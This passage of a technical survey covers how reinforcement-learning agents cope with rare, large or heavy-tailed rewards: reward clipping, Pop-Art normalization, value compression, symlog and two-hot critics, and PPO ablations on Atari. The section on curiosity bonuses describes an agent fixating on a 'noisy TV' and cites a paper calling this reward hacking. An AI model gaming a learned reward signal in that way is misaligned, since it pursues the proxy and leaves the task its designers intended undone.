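where n is the approximate number of times the agent has taken the same action in similar states. A hash function, which assigns similar states to the same counter, supplies this count. With the best setting they found, C = 0.015, and with ε = 0.05, the threshold is 0.16 after 10 visits, 13 after 1,000 and 118 after 10,000. At first, the agent therefore discards nearly every reward.

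The task was MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill and receives −1 at every step until it reaches the top. Zhuang and Sui added stable noise with a scale of 5, which exceeds 100 in size on about one step in 45. Over 24 seeds, Heavy-DQN quickly reached a nearly optimal policy. DQN got stuck in worse policies, both without clipping and with rewards clipped to between −5 and 5, the best fixed range Zhuang and Sui found.

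### What symmetric noise leaves out

These designs isolate the estimation problem well. Heavy-DQN differs from the methods it is compared with only in how it treats rewards, so that difference explains the gap. The results are good evidence that noise alone can make an agent fail, even on an easy task.

These experiments are much weaker evidence about real jackpots. Symmetric noise has as many extreme gains as losses, so an agent can discard both without changing the mean much. It could even use the median, which equals the mean for such noise. On lever B, the median is zero and the rare jackpots make up the whole mean. With the coefficient tuned for MountainCar, Heavy-DQN's threshold would not reach 1,000 until about the 94,000th visit, and every jackpot before then would count as zero.

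MountainCar is also an easy test for fixed clipping. Clipping the noisy rewards to between −5 and 5 roughly halves the average penalty at every step, so the fastest route to the top is still the best. The comparison therefore shows how well each method copes with noise when clipping doesn't change the ranking of policies, as it does with lever B.

In SixArms and DoubleChain, the best option was always one of the heavy-tailed ones, so an algorithm would have done well just by favoring noisy options. A reversed design, in which a heavy-tailed option is slightly worse than a steady one, would test for the same kind of mistake as with lever C, where the agent keeps choosing an option because of a lucky draw.

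Recent theory also depends on whether the extreme values are losses or gains. *Quantile of Means* (2026) replaces exploration bonuses with an ensemble of estimates and extends its regret bound to heavy-tailed losses with finite but unknown variance, but the proof requires the losses to be non-negative. A small sample usually misses a rare large loss, which makes the option look better than it is, so the agent returns to it and discovers the loss. An agent that misses a rare large gain underrates the option and has no reason to return to it.

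### Making rare events common in a simulator

If a simulator is available, the agent does not have to wait for rare events to occur by chance. In *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008) consider events such as a failed network link or a sudden gust of wind, which happen independently of the agent's actions but greatly affect its return. They make the simulator produce the event more often, then correct for this with importance sampling. If an event has true probability p and the simulator produces it with probability q, the learner multiplies the update target by p/q when the event happens and by (1−p)/(1−q) when it does not.

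If lever B's jackpot pays 20 with probability 50% instead of 1,000 with probability 1%, the mean is still 10, but the standard deviation of a single pull falls from about 99 to 10. After 20 pulls, the standard error of the average payoff is 2.2 instead of 22, and the chance of seeing no jackpot falls from 82% to about one in a million.

Frank and colleagues adjust the simulator's rare-event probability during learning so that events occur in proportion to their share of the value. They compared this method with ordinary temporal-difference learning, which estimates values with one-step updates, in randomly generated environments with a one-in-1,000 event worth about 10,000. The ordinary method's estimates were less accurate over 70 runs, even though 2,300 of its transitions were counted as a single step so that it would usually see at least one event per step. A larger test simulated a telecommunications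 network of ten cities in which each link failed about once in four years. The method raised the failure rate to about once every 54 days per link and converged much sooner than the ordinary method, which reached the same answer on longer runs.

That work estimates the value of a fixed policy and requires the user to know the event and its true probability. In *OFFER*, Ciosek and Whiteson (2017) improve the policy at the same time. Their algorithm chooses which simulator settings to change by looking for those that reduce the variance of the policy gradient. They modified MountainCar so that 1% of episodes shift the landscape and multiply all penalties by 1,000. If the two kinds of episode are otherwise about equally hard, the rare ones account for 91% of the expected penalty.

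Over 48 runs, an ordinary policy-gradient agent improved on the normal episodes but hardly at all on the rare ones, so its overall performance barely changed. OFFER raised the share of rare episodes to between 80% and 90% and did far better overall. With separate features for the two kinds of episode, it learned the normal ones more slowly, an acceptable trade-off because they contribute so little to overall performance. It caught up on the normal episodes when the features were shared, because what it learned from the rare ones carried over.

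Another option is to change the search method. In *Policy Search with Rare Significant Events* (2021), Ecoffet and André had an agent look for a cooperative partner among candidates, most of whom would refuse any offer. Each episode contained at most one positive reward. Policy gradient methods performed worse as willing partners became rarer, since most of the data carried no gradient information. An evolution strategy, which searches directly over whole policies, performed equally well however rare they were.

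Some rare events are easier to learn about than a jackpot. *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* (2024) shows that an agent can predict some events accurately from records much shorter than the typical wait for one. For example, if an accident happens only after three successive failures, each with a probability of 10%, it occurs on average once in 1,000 attempts. A few hundred attempts still contain enough partial failures to estimate the probability of each stage, and one-step updates combine those estimates. This doesn't work for a lever that pays out in a single random draw, because there are no intermediate stages to learn from.

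### The noisy TV

When rewards are too rare to find by chance, a common remedy is to give the agent a curiosity bonus. A network predicts the next observation, and the agent earns extra reward for going where the prediction is wrong:

bonus = ‖predicted features − actual features‖².

As the network learns about a place, its prediction error there should shrink and the agent should move on. This fails when a screen shows random images, because nobody can predict the next image and the error never goes away. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces this noisy-TV problem to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991.

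In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested the thought experiment in a simulated maze of nine rooms with a reward only at the far end. Agents with a bonus typically learned to reach the goal every time, while agents without one never found it. Adding a TV and an action that changed the channel at random slowed learning drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after enough training.

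Even a moderate, bounded bonus can cause this if it lasts. Burda and colleagues keep the bonus at a moderate scale by dividing it by a running estimate of the spread of its discounted sum. But with γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.01 at every step is worth 1 in total if it never fades, whereas a reward of 1 that is 100 steps away is worth only 0.37. Clipping or rescaling alone cannot fix the problem, because the TV still gives a larger bonus than places the agent has already learned to predict.

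The randomness is in the observations, and the bonus turns it into reward. The bonus is meant to stand for learning something useful, so the failure is more like an error in a learned reward than ordinary reward noise. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) accordingly describes watching the TV as reward hacking.

Several early remedies worked only in part. One computes the prediction error from features that the agent can influence, which stops the agent from seeking out a TV that flickers by itself but fails if the agent can control the TV. Another, random network distillation, rewards the agent for failing to predict the output of a fixed random network. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) tested it in a maze where the agent could watch random images at any time, and those images still earned the highest bonuses. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) found that an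 agent with this bonus spent two to four times as long in a room with a noisy TV as an agent trained to reach specified goals. Yet success fell by about 11% for the agent with the bonus and 8% for the goal-trained agent, so time spent watching the TV is a poor measure of harm to the task.

A more direct remedy, also from Schmidhuber's early work, is to reward improvement in predictions instead of prediction error. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) trains a second network to estimate how large the prediction error would have been before the latest update. The bonus is that estimate minus the current error, both on a logarithmic scale. At a noisy TV the two are equal on average, so the bonus is about zero from early on.

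The experiment used a version of MountainCar in which one extra action replaces the agent's observation with random numbers, and measured how much of the state space each agent visited. Adding the noise reduced the new method's coverage by 12%, from 76.5% to 67.0%, while six rival methods lost between 33% and 86%. The most successful rival, which rewards disagreement among several networks, fell from 91.2% to 61.0%, so it explored more than the new method without noise and only slightly less with noise. The 6-point difference under noise could easily be chance, because the experiment used only five seeds and the new method's standard deviation was nearly 15 points. The evidence that the new method loses less coverage when noise is added is stronger than the evidence that it explores better under noise.

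Prediction error can also stay flat or temporarily rise while a network is still learning. A bonus based on a decline in that error then disappears too early. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) therefore proposes measuring learning by how the network's parameters change during training.

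## Atari experiments on reward clipping and adaptive normalization

The Atari benchmark consists of 57 Atari 2600 games. A strong agent scores about 30 in Freeway and over 400,000 in Asterix, so most of the difficulty comes from differences in scale between games. Some games also have genuine rewards that are large but rare.

### Why DQN clipped rewards

DQN trains its network to reduce the squared gap between its estimate Q(s,a) and the target r + γ·max Q(s′,a′). The gradient grows with that gap, so a learning rate that suits a game with single-point rewards would produce very large steps in a game that awards 1,000 points at once. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) wanted to use the same network and settings for all seven games, so they set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 during training. They evaluated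 the agent on its real scores, and it beat all earlier methods on six games and a human expert on three. They warned that this clipping could hurt performance because the agent cannot tell large rewards from small ones.

Atari scores change by whole points, so setting every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 has the same effect as clipping rewards to between −1 and 1. The 2015 version of DQN made clipping the standard form of this rule. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) note in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* that this version also clipped the prediction errors. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, clipping rewards keeps discounted returns between −100 and 100 in every game.

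Clipping changes the agent's goal. If a game has no negative rewards, an agent trained on clipped rewards maximizes how often it gets rewards and ignores how large they are. *Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a one-throw bowling game in which the reward is the number of pins knocked down. After clipping, any policy that always hits at least one pin is optimal.

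Adding chance makes the problem worse. Suppose a safe throw always knocks down one pin, while a risky throw knocks down all ten 90% of the time and misses otherwise. The safe throw is worth 1 on average and the risky throw 9. After clipping, the safe throw is still worth 1 but the risky throw is worth only 0.9, so the agent learns to prefer the safe throw, and more data would only reinforce this error.

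In the full Atari game of Bowling, Pohlen and colleagues list a score of 30 for Rainbow, an agent that combines several improvements to DQN and learns from clipped rewards. Random play scores 35 and an average human scores 161. Clipping gives the agent the same reward for knocking down one pin as for ten, which removes the incentive to aim for ten. Poor exploration may also have contributed to the low score.

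Skiing has a similar problem. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot et al., 2020) explains that the player loses five seconds for each missed gate but receives the penalty only at the end of the run. Clipping reduces that final penalty to −1, however many gates the player missed.

### How Pop-Art works

Van Hasselt and colleagues proposed normalizing the training targets instead of clipping the rewards. They called the method Pop-Art, for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets". The network predicts a normalized value n(s) = w·f(s) + b, where f(s) is the output of its last hidden layer and w and b are the weights and bias of its final layer. The actual value estimate is σ·n(s) + μ, where μ and σ are a running mean and scale. When a new target Y arrives, the method does the following:

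1. Update the running mean and the running mean square: μ′ = (1−β)μ + βY and ν′ = (1−β)ν + βY².
2. Compute the new scale, σ′ = √(ν′ − μ′²).
3. Change the final layer to w′ = (σ/σ′)·w and b′ = (σb + μ − μ′)/σ′, which leaves every value estimate exactly as it was.
4. Train the network towards the normalized target, (Y − μ′)/σ′.

The step size β, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the statistics follow new data. Suppose β = 0.01, the mean is 10, the scale is 5 and a target of 1,000 arrives. Under the old statistics, the normalized target would be 198. The update raises the mean to 19.9 and the scale to 98.6, so the network trains towards 9.9 instead. Without step 3, the new statistics would also change every other estimate. For example, the estimate for a state with a normalized value of 1 would rise from 15 to 118.5.

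Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that no normalized target can exceed √((1−β)/β) in absolute value, because an extreme target also increases the scale that divides it. If the target lies a distance d from the old mean, it lies (1−β)d from the new one, and the new variance is (1−β)(σ² + βd²). The ratio of distance to scale approaches √((1−β)/β) as d grows but never reaches it. This limit is 9.95 for β = 0.01 and about 100 for β = 10⁻⁴. The proof does not depend on the distribution of targets, so the bound holds even for rewards with infinite variance.

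Van Hasselt and colleagues also show that Pop-Art is equivalent to plain gradient descent with the final layer's updates left at full size and the lower layers' updates divided by σ². Without this scaling, doubling all targets doubles the updates to the final layer but quadruples the updates to the layers below, because both the errors and the final-layer weights are twice as large. With Pop-Art, a very large reward still makes the value estimate jump, much as it does in the ordinary Bellman update, but it no longer disrupts the features that the network uses for every other state.

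After the jackpot, the protection slows learning in the lower layers. In the example, the scale is almost 20 times larger than before, so an ordinary error changes these layers about 390 times less. If all later targets resemble the earlier ones, the scale takes about 485 of them to fall back to 10. A larger β shortens this period but makes the scale less steady.

### A test with rare large targets

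To study rare events in isolation, van Hasselt and colleagues trained a small network to convert 16 binary digits into the number they represent. Inputs were random numbers from 0 to 1,023, except that every thousandth was 65,535, written as sixteen ones. Each run had 5,000 samples, so the network saw about five of these rare targets. They repeated the experiment 50 times and chose the best settings for each method from a grid.

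Plain gradient descent needed a learning rate of about 0.0003 to avoid harmful updates from the rare large targets, and it hardly improved between them. Normalization without the final-layer correction allowed a rate ten times higher, but errors on the small numbers rose after every rare target. Pop-Art, which includes the correction, used the same higher rate and performed much better. It worked best with a β of about 0.3, at which no normalized target exceeds 1.5, while normalization alone needed a β of 0.0001.

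The rare target in this test always came with the same input, and six of the digits were 1 only in that input, so the network could learn to predict the target. The experiment is good evidence that a rare large target need not ruin a network's other predictions. It is little help in estimating the mean of a random jackpot, such as a slot machine's, because no input signals when the jackpot will come.

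### Results on 57 games

Van Hasselt and colleagues then trained Double DQN, a DQN variant that overestimates values less, on each of the 57 games separately. They compared clipped rewards, unclipped rewards, and unclipped rewards with Pop-Art, and recorded the typical size of the gradient in each game. With unclipped rewards, this size varied by more than six orders of magnitude across 95% of the games, too much for any single learning rate to suit them all. It varied by almost four orders of magnitude with clipping and by less than two with Pop-Art, from about 1 to 20.

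Clipping left a wide range because it equalizes the size of rewards but not their frequency. With γ = 0.99, a game that gives a clipped reward at every step has values near 100, while one that gives a clipped reward every hundredth step has values near 1.

Normalized scores put random play at 0% and a human player at 100%. Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping in 32 of the 57 games, with a median difference of +0.4% and a mean difference of +34%. Fair coin tosses would produce 32 or more heads out of 57 about one time in five, so the count alone is no evidence of an improvement. The mean is far above the median because of large changes in some games. Scores rose dramatically in Gopher and Centipede and fell substantially in Video Pinball and Star Gunner. The aim was to remove clipping without losing overall performance, and the results support the claim that Pop-Art does this better than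 they support a claim that it is generally superior.

*Preserving Outputs Precisely while Adaptively Rescaling Targets* (van Hasselt and Hessel, 2018) uses Ms. Pac-Man to show why unclipped rewards can help. Pellets in the game are worth 10 points each, and ghosts are worth between 200 and 1,600. An agent trained on clipped rewards gets the same reward for eating a ghost as for eating a pellet, and it never chases ghosts. With Pop-Art, the agent learned to chase ghosts and scored higher.

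In Time Pilot, replacing reward clipping with Pop-Art lowered the score. The Pop-Art agent learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which earns many points and advances the game to the next level. The agent with clipped rewards ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, a safer strategy that earned more points in the long run.

Van Hasselt and colleagues partly blame the short horizon. Both agents used γ = 0.99, so they considered only the next dozen or so seconds, and a reward 500 steps away counted for less than 1% of its size, although the final score is not discounted. Pop-Art restored the true size of each reward but kept the discounting, whose distortion clipping happened to counteract in Time Pilot.

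### One agent for all the games

Those experiments used a separate network for each game. Differences in scale matter more when one network learns every game at once, because the games with the largest returns dominate its updates. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (Hessel, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) tested this with IMPALA, an agent that collects experience on many machines in parallel and trains a policy and a critic.

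They gave the critic a separate output for each game, with its own running mean and scale, and used the same statistics to normalize the policy updates. The policy had no game label as input, so it could identify the game only from the screen. Without clipping, the running mean exceeded 2,500 in Crazy Climber but never passed 15 in Bowling.

| Rewards in training | Median score, IMPALA | Median score, IMPALA with Pop-Art |
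|---|---|---|
| Clipped | 59.7% | 110.7% |
| Unclipped | 0.3% | 107.0% |

The median of 0.3% means that, without clipping or normalization, the agent learned almost nothing in at least half of the games. Pop-Art helped even with clipped rewards, because games still differ in how often they give rewards and how well the agent plays them. To check whether the extra outputs explained the improvement, Hessel and colleagues trained another agent with separate outputs but no normalization, and it did slightly worse than the original IMPALA. The large effect and this control make the experiment much stronger evidence for normalization than the single-game comparison.

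The Atari results provide less evidence about sudden extremes. Hessel and colleagues trained the network on each batch before updating the normalization statistics, so the bound on normalized targets did not apply to the first large reward of a given kind. They mention updating the statistics first as an option but found it unnecessary on these games.

### Compressing values instead of rewards

Pohlen and colleagues kept the raw rewards and compressed the value estimates. Their network learns h(Q) instead of Q, where

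h(z) = sign(z)·(√(|z|+1) − 1) + εz, with ε = 0.01.

This function turns 100 into about 10 and 1,000 into about 41. The small term εz keeps its inverse, h⁻¹, from becoming too steep. An update with the transformed Bellman operator has three steps:

1. Take the network's estimate for the best action in the next state and undo the compression with h⁻¹.
2. Multiply the result by γ and add the raw reward.
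3. Compress the sum with h and train the network towards it.

Pohlen and colleagues prove that, if rewards and transitions are deterministic, repeating this update converges to h(Q\*), where Q\* is the optimal value function. Because h is strictly increasing, the action with the highest Q\* also has the highest h(Q\*), so the best policy stays the same.

When outcomes are random, the network learns the average of the compressed outcomes. If all outcomes are gains, this is lower than the compressed value of the average outcome, so the agent behaves as if it were averse to risk, even though risk aversion is not part of its intended objective. The table compares some one-step choices.

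| Option | True mean | Mean after clipping | Mean after h |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pin for certain | 1 | 1 | 0.42 |
| 90% chance of ten pins | 9 | 0.9 | 2.17 |
| 20 for certain | 20 | 1 | 3.78 |
| 10% chance of 300 | 30 | 0.1 | 1.93 |
| 1% chance of 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.41 |

The transformation corrects the choice in bowling. But it gives a guaranteed reward of 20 almost twice the transformed value of a 10% chance of 300, which averages 30. The agent treats that gamble as equal to a guaranteed reward of about 7.2. The last row shows the jackpot lever from earlier, which has a slightly lower transformed value than a lever that always gives 1.

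The bias is reversed for losses. A guaranteed loss of 20 becomes −3.78 and a 10% chance of losing 300 becomes −1.93, so the agent prefers the gamble even though its average loss is 30. Such an agent would do too little to avoid rare, large losses.

Pohlen and colleagues also prove that, in stochastic environments, the update is a contraction if γ < 1/(L·L′), where L = 0.51 is the steepest slope of h and L′ = 100 bounds the slope of its inverse. Even then, it may converge to something other than h(Q\*). The condition requires a γ below about 0.02, but they trained with 0.999. They acknowledge this gap, and the evidence that the method works in practice comes from experiments.

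Their agent beat the average human in 39 of 42 games with its standard network and in 40 with a larger one, compared with at most 32 for earlier agents. The transformation was only one of several changes. The agent also learned from an expert player's demonstrations, which supplied a quarter of every training batch. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 lengthened its horizon from about 100 steps to 1,000, and an extra training term kept the network stable at that setting.

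Pohlen and colleagues removed the main components one at a time on six games. Without the transformation, training was still stable but scores were significantly worse. The other components also mattered. Without the stabilizing term, performance eventually collapsed, and without demonstrations, the agent did far worse in games with sparse rewards.

They also replaced the transformation with Pop-Art, which learned in some games but did significantly worse overall. They suggest that this happened because expert demonstrations put highly rewarding states into the training batches from the start, before the running statistics had adapted. Even when the statistics update first, a small β allows normalized targets far larger than usual.

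Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues later used the same transformation in Agent57, which in 2020 became the first agent to beat the human benchmark in all 57 games. Agent57 trains 32 policies with different amounts of exploration and values of γ from 0.99 to 0.9999. A bandit algorithm chooses among them at the start of each episode, using the raw, undiscounted score as its reward. The agent also estimates the game's reward and its own curiosity bonus with separate networks, because a single network was often unstable when the two differed in scale and frequency. Agent57's success is weak evidence for the transformation because the agent included so many other changes.

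### Scaling the errors

Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021), in *Return-based Scaling*, sought a simpler method with no settings to tune. It divides each prediction error by a number σ, leaving the rewards and value estimates in their original units:

σ² = Var(R) + Var(γ)·E[G²].

R is the reward at one step and G is the return. The discount factor has a variance here because it drops to zero at the last step of an episode. The second term, which includes this variance, matters when rewards hardly vary. Suppose every episode lasts 100 steps and gives a reward of 1 at each step, without discounting. The variance of the reward is zero, so dividing by its standard deviation is impossible, but the network still has to learn returns between 1 and 100. The formula gives a σ of about 5.8.

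The method computes these statistics from all the data the agent has seen, so the scale changes slowly once there is enough data. It also checks the current batch, to prevent a first large reward from causing a huge update before the statistics include it. Rewards with infinite variance, which the Atari experiments do not test, would still keep σ rising. For the Pareto reward with tail index 1.5, σ would grow roughly as the sixth root of the number of draws, or tenfold for every millionfold increase in data.

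Schaul and colleagues trained a recurrent descendant of DQN on all 57 games, with one random seed per game. When the agent learned a single value function, return-based scaling did not meaningfully change its scores. This is probably because they used the Adam optimizer, which divides each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradient and so already removes much of the difference in scale. They could not test this explanation by switching to plain gradient descent, because the agent then played about as well as a random one.

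Scaling helped greatly when one network learned ten value functions, one for each combination of five discount factors and clipped or unclipped rewards. Adam rescales only the combined gradient, so the functions with the largest errors can still dominate the shared layers. This agrees with the multi-task results of Hessel and colleagues, where normalization was also most useful when several targets shared one network.

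Asterix is a test of stability because its six-digit score counter resets at one million, which the agent receives as a reward of −1,000,000. In the setup with ten value functions, Pop-Art's performance collapsed repeatedly, while return-based scaling stayed stable. Schaul and colleagues attribute the collapses to Pop-Art's fast-moving statistics.

Their settings may have contributed. They used β = 0.001, which in theory limits normalized targets to a magnitude of about 32, but they also capped the scale at 1,000. With that cap, a target of −1,000,000 normalizes to about −1,000, so the bound fails for the event it should control. The penalty is also an artefact of the counter resetting. The best policy for the recorded reward is to stop scoring just before the reset, which human players would not consider better play.

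A constant offset in the returns can slow learning even when their scale is not a problem. In Skiing, returns are far below zero, and a network whose estimates start near zero can need 500 million frames to make its average estimate accurate. In a preliminary experiment with three seeds, Schaul and colleagues initialized the network's output to the average return. The agent passed human level in under two billion frames, compared with 78 billion for Agent57.

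### Why clipping remains in use

Clipping gave the best overall score in Schaul and colleagues' comparison of methods for a single value function, ahead of Pop-Art, a compression like Pohlen and colleagues' and return-based scaling. They point out that many Atari games are designed so that collecting many rewards, whatever their size, leads to a high score. In Ms. Pac-Man, they found that a policy optimized for clipped rewards could earn more real points than one optimized for the true rewards, the reverse of van Hasselt and colleagues' result. Their agent was newer than van Hasselt and colleagues' and used a longer horizon, and because they ran only one seed per game, the reversal may be partly chance.

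Their agent has ten value functions, and a bandit algorithm picks which one to follow in each episode according to the real score. The agent can therefore pursue clipped rewards in games where that works and true rewards elsewhere. Schaul and colleagues think this explains a good part of its advantage over agents with one value function. The method requires a trustworthy final score to choose by, which Atari provides.

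*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still describes clipping rewards to between −1 and 1 as standard for DQN and presents Pop-Art as an alternative that works for rewards spanning several orders of magnitude. Other current rescaling methods include symlog, which compresses training targets logarithmically, and group normalization, which compares a language model's answers to the same prompt with one another.

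Capping rewards can also help in machine control. *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control* (2026) includes experiments with the Pendubot, a two-link arm that a controller must balance upright with a single motor. Rare moments of high speed produced extreme returns, and those few samples strongly influenced the critic's estimates. Capping the reward made the critic's errors much smaller, although these were measured with a single random seed. It also restored much of the performance in settings where the raw reward had failed and did no harm where it had worked. Losing the exact size of an extreme value does little harm here, unlike in stock trading, because the designer wants a balanced arm and the reward is only a means to that end.

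## Ablation studies of log compression, classification losses and gradient clipping

Strong agents usually combine many components, so it is hard to tell from their scores how much any one contributes. An ablation study switches one component on or off and keeps the rest fixed. A drop-one ablation removes a component from the complete agent, while an add-one ablation adds a component to a plain agent. The two can give different results. For example, if two components both correct the scale of rewards, removing either may not hurt performance because the other still corrects it, although adding either to a plain agent would help greatly.

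### How DreamerV3 handles large rewards

The DreamerV3 agent learns a model of its environment and trains its policy and critic on sequences simulated with that model. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (2025), Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues ran it with a single configuration on more than 150 tasks, whose rewards differ widely in scale. It was the first agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human data.

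One of its devices is symlog, a logarithm that also accepts negative numbers. Its inverse is symexp:

symlog(x) = sign(x)·ln(|x| + 1)

symexp(x) = sign(x)·(e^|x| − 1)

Symlog barely changes numbers near zero, but it turns 1,000 into 6.9 and a million into 13.8.

Two-hot encoding turns value prediction into classification. The critic assigns a probability to each of a fixed set of values, called bins, and its estimate is the probability-weighted average of the bins. During training, the encoding splits each target between the two nearest bins so that their weighted average equals the target. With adjacent bins at 900 and 1,100, for example, a target of 950 is split into a weight of 0.75 on 900 and 0.25 on 1,100.

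The critic then minimizes the cross-entropy −Σ qᵢ log pᵢ, where qᵢ is the target weight on bin i and pᵢ is the predicted probability. The gradient with respect to the network's raw output for bin i is pᵢ − qᵢ, which lies between −1 and 1 however large the target value is.

DreamerV3 applies percentile scaling to returns in the policy update. It takes the difference between the 95th and 5th percentiles of the returns in a batch, smooths it over time, and divides the returns by the result if it exceeds 1. Hafner and colleagues chose percentiles because a single outlier can inflate the full range. They avoided the standard deviation because dividing by a very small value amplifies noise when rewards are sparse.

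How much normalization shrinks a large return depends on how common such returns are. If 10% of returns are 300 and the rest are zero, the percentile range is 300, so the large returns are scaled to 1. If 1% are 1,000 and the rest are zero, both percentiles are zero and the large returns keep their full size. Dividing by the standard deviation would reduce them to about 10. DreamerV3 still limits the resulting update by clipping the gradient for each weight matrix at 30% of that matrix's norm, regardless of the scale of the rewards.

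Removing any one robustness technique lowered average performance across 14 tasks, though each technique mattered only on some of them. Two techniques for training the world model had the largest effect, followed by return scaling and two-hot prediction.

### Averaging logarithms or raw values

The critic in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) changed between the first preprint and the 2025 version. In the preprint, it compressed returns with symlog, used 255 bins spaced evenly from −20 to 20, averaged the bins and applied symexp to their average. In the 2025 version, it placed the bins on the raw scale, from symexp(−20) to symexp(20), and averaged them on that scale.

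The order makes a difference whenever the same state can lead to different returns. Cross-entropy training moves the predicted probabilities towards the average of the target weights. In the preprint's version, the average over bins is then the mean of symlog(G), where G is the return, and the final estimate is symexp(E[symlog(G)]). The logarithm flattens as returns grow, so a rare large return adds little to this mean. With bins bᵢ on the raw scale, the estimate is

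Σ bᵢ·E[qᵢ(G)] = E[Σ bᵢ·qᵢ(G)] = E[G],

because the weights for each return average back to that return.

| Option | True mean | Average of logs, mapped back | Average over raw-scale bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for certain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 for certain | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 10% chance of 300 | 30 | 0.77 | 30 |
| 1% chance of 1,000 | 10 | 0.07 | 10 |

The log-space average puts both gambles below a guaranteed reward of 1. The bias is much stronger than with Pohlen and colleagues' square-root compression, under which the 1% jackpot is worth almost as much as a guaranteed 1. Log-space averaging also shrinks rare losses, so a 1% chance of losing 1,000 counts as a loss of only 0.07.

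Raw-scale bins avoid this bias, but they do not make a heavy-tailed mean easier to estimate. For a single state, the best fit to the observed returns is their sample average, which converges slowly when returns are heavy-tailed. Very wide bins also make the estimate sensitive to small errors in probability. The top bin is about 485 million, so an excess probability of one in a million there adds 485 to the estimate. DreamerV3 starts with the critic's output weights at zero, which makes all bins equally likely, so the positive and negative bins cancel in the initial estimate.

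### How PPO works

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a widely used policy-gradient algorithm that trains a policy and a critic together. It repeats four steps:

1. Collect a batch of experience with the current policy.
2. Compute each action's advantage A, the amount by which the outcome was better than the critic expected.
3. Take several gradient steps on the same batch, raising the probability of actions with positive advantages and lowering that of actions with negative ones.
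4. Discard the batch and collect a new one.

After the first gradient step, the policy no longer matches the one that collected the data. PPO corrects for this with the likelihood ratio ρ, the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. It maximizes the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A),

where ε is a small number such as 0.1, unrelated to the ε in the moment condition. If A is positive, raising ρ above 1.1 brings no further gain, so that sample stops contributing to the gradient. The same happens for a negative A once ρ falls below 0.9.

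This clipping limits the probability ratio ρ but not the advantage A. Standard implementations also normalize advantages by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Among 4,096 samples, a single enormous advantage then becomes at most about 64, but the others shrink towards zero.

The advantage usually mixes observed rewards with the critic's estimates. With a common setting, λ = 0.95, a reward that arrives l steps later enters directly at 0.95^l of its discounted size, or 0.6% at 100 steps, and the critic supplies the rest. If the critic averages logarithms, a rare, very large reward can therefore have little effect on the policy when it is many steps away, though an immediate one still enters in full.

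### DreamerV3's devices in PPO

In *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks*, Sullivan, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested whether DreamerV3's techniques work in other agents by adding them to an established PPO implementation. They ran add-one and drop-one ablations on 57 Atari games and 35 simulated control tasks, with three seeds per game and five per control task, using more than 10,000 GPU hours. The control tasks are a useful contrast because their total rewards always lie between 0 and 1,000, while maximum Atari scores range from 10 to 89 million.

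When rewards were clipped, PPO scored about the same on Atari with all the devices as with none. When they weren't clipped, plain PPO did badly, but adding all the devices brought its score almost back to the level it reached with clipped rewards.

Symlog accounted for most of the recovery in Atari scores without reward clipping. Adding it alone improved them greatly, and it was the only technique whose removal from the full set lowered them. When returns already had a reasonable scale, adding symlog alone made PPO slightly worse.

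Two-hot encoding generally hurt performance. On the control tasks, adding it alone lowered scores, and removing it from the full set raised them. On Atari, even the combination of two-hot encoding and symlog scored below plain PPO. Percentile scaling helped slightly without reward clipping and hurt slightly with it.

Clipping the critic's loss may have exaggerated the benefit of symlog by holding back the agent trained without it. PPO's standard code includes this clipping, which stops an estimate from moving much more than ε while the agent trains on one batch. Sullivan and colleagues left it on with ε = 0.1, which is very restrictive when raw returns are in the thousands. Symlog turns a return of 5,000 into about 8.5, so if the limit applies to the compressed value, a move of 0.1 changes the estimated return by about 10%.

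The study also used the preprint's version of symlog, so its two-hot results don't show how bins on the raw scale would perform. The experiments compare game scores, so they are good evidence about differences in reward scale but weak evidence about rare, large random rewards.

### Why classification helped elsewhere

Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024) argued strongly for classification in *Stop Regressing*, a large study that replaced the squared error in value learning with cross-entropy in several kinds of agent. Their preferred method, HL-Gauss, centres a normal curve on each target and gives each bin the share of the curve that falls inside it. They usually set the curve's standard deviation to 0.75 bin widths, so most of the weight falls on about six neighbouring bins.

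On 60 Atari games with five seeds each, DQN scored substantially higher with HL-Gauss than with squared error. HL-Gauss also beat C51, a method that learns the distribution of returns. In simulated robot manipulation, the best performance with HL-Gauss was 67% higher than with squared error.

These results conflict less with the PPO study than they appear to, because plain two-hot encoding also did worse than squared error in Farebrother and colleagues' online Atari experiments, and Sullivan and colleagues never tested HL-Gauss. Two-hot encoding treats neighbouring bins as unrelated classes, whereas the network learns from HL-Gauss's normal curve that nearby values are similar. When Farebrother and colleagues varied the number of bins, the best width for the curve stayed about the same in units of value, which supports this explanation.

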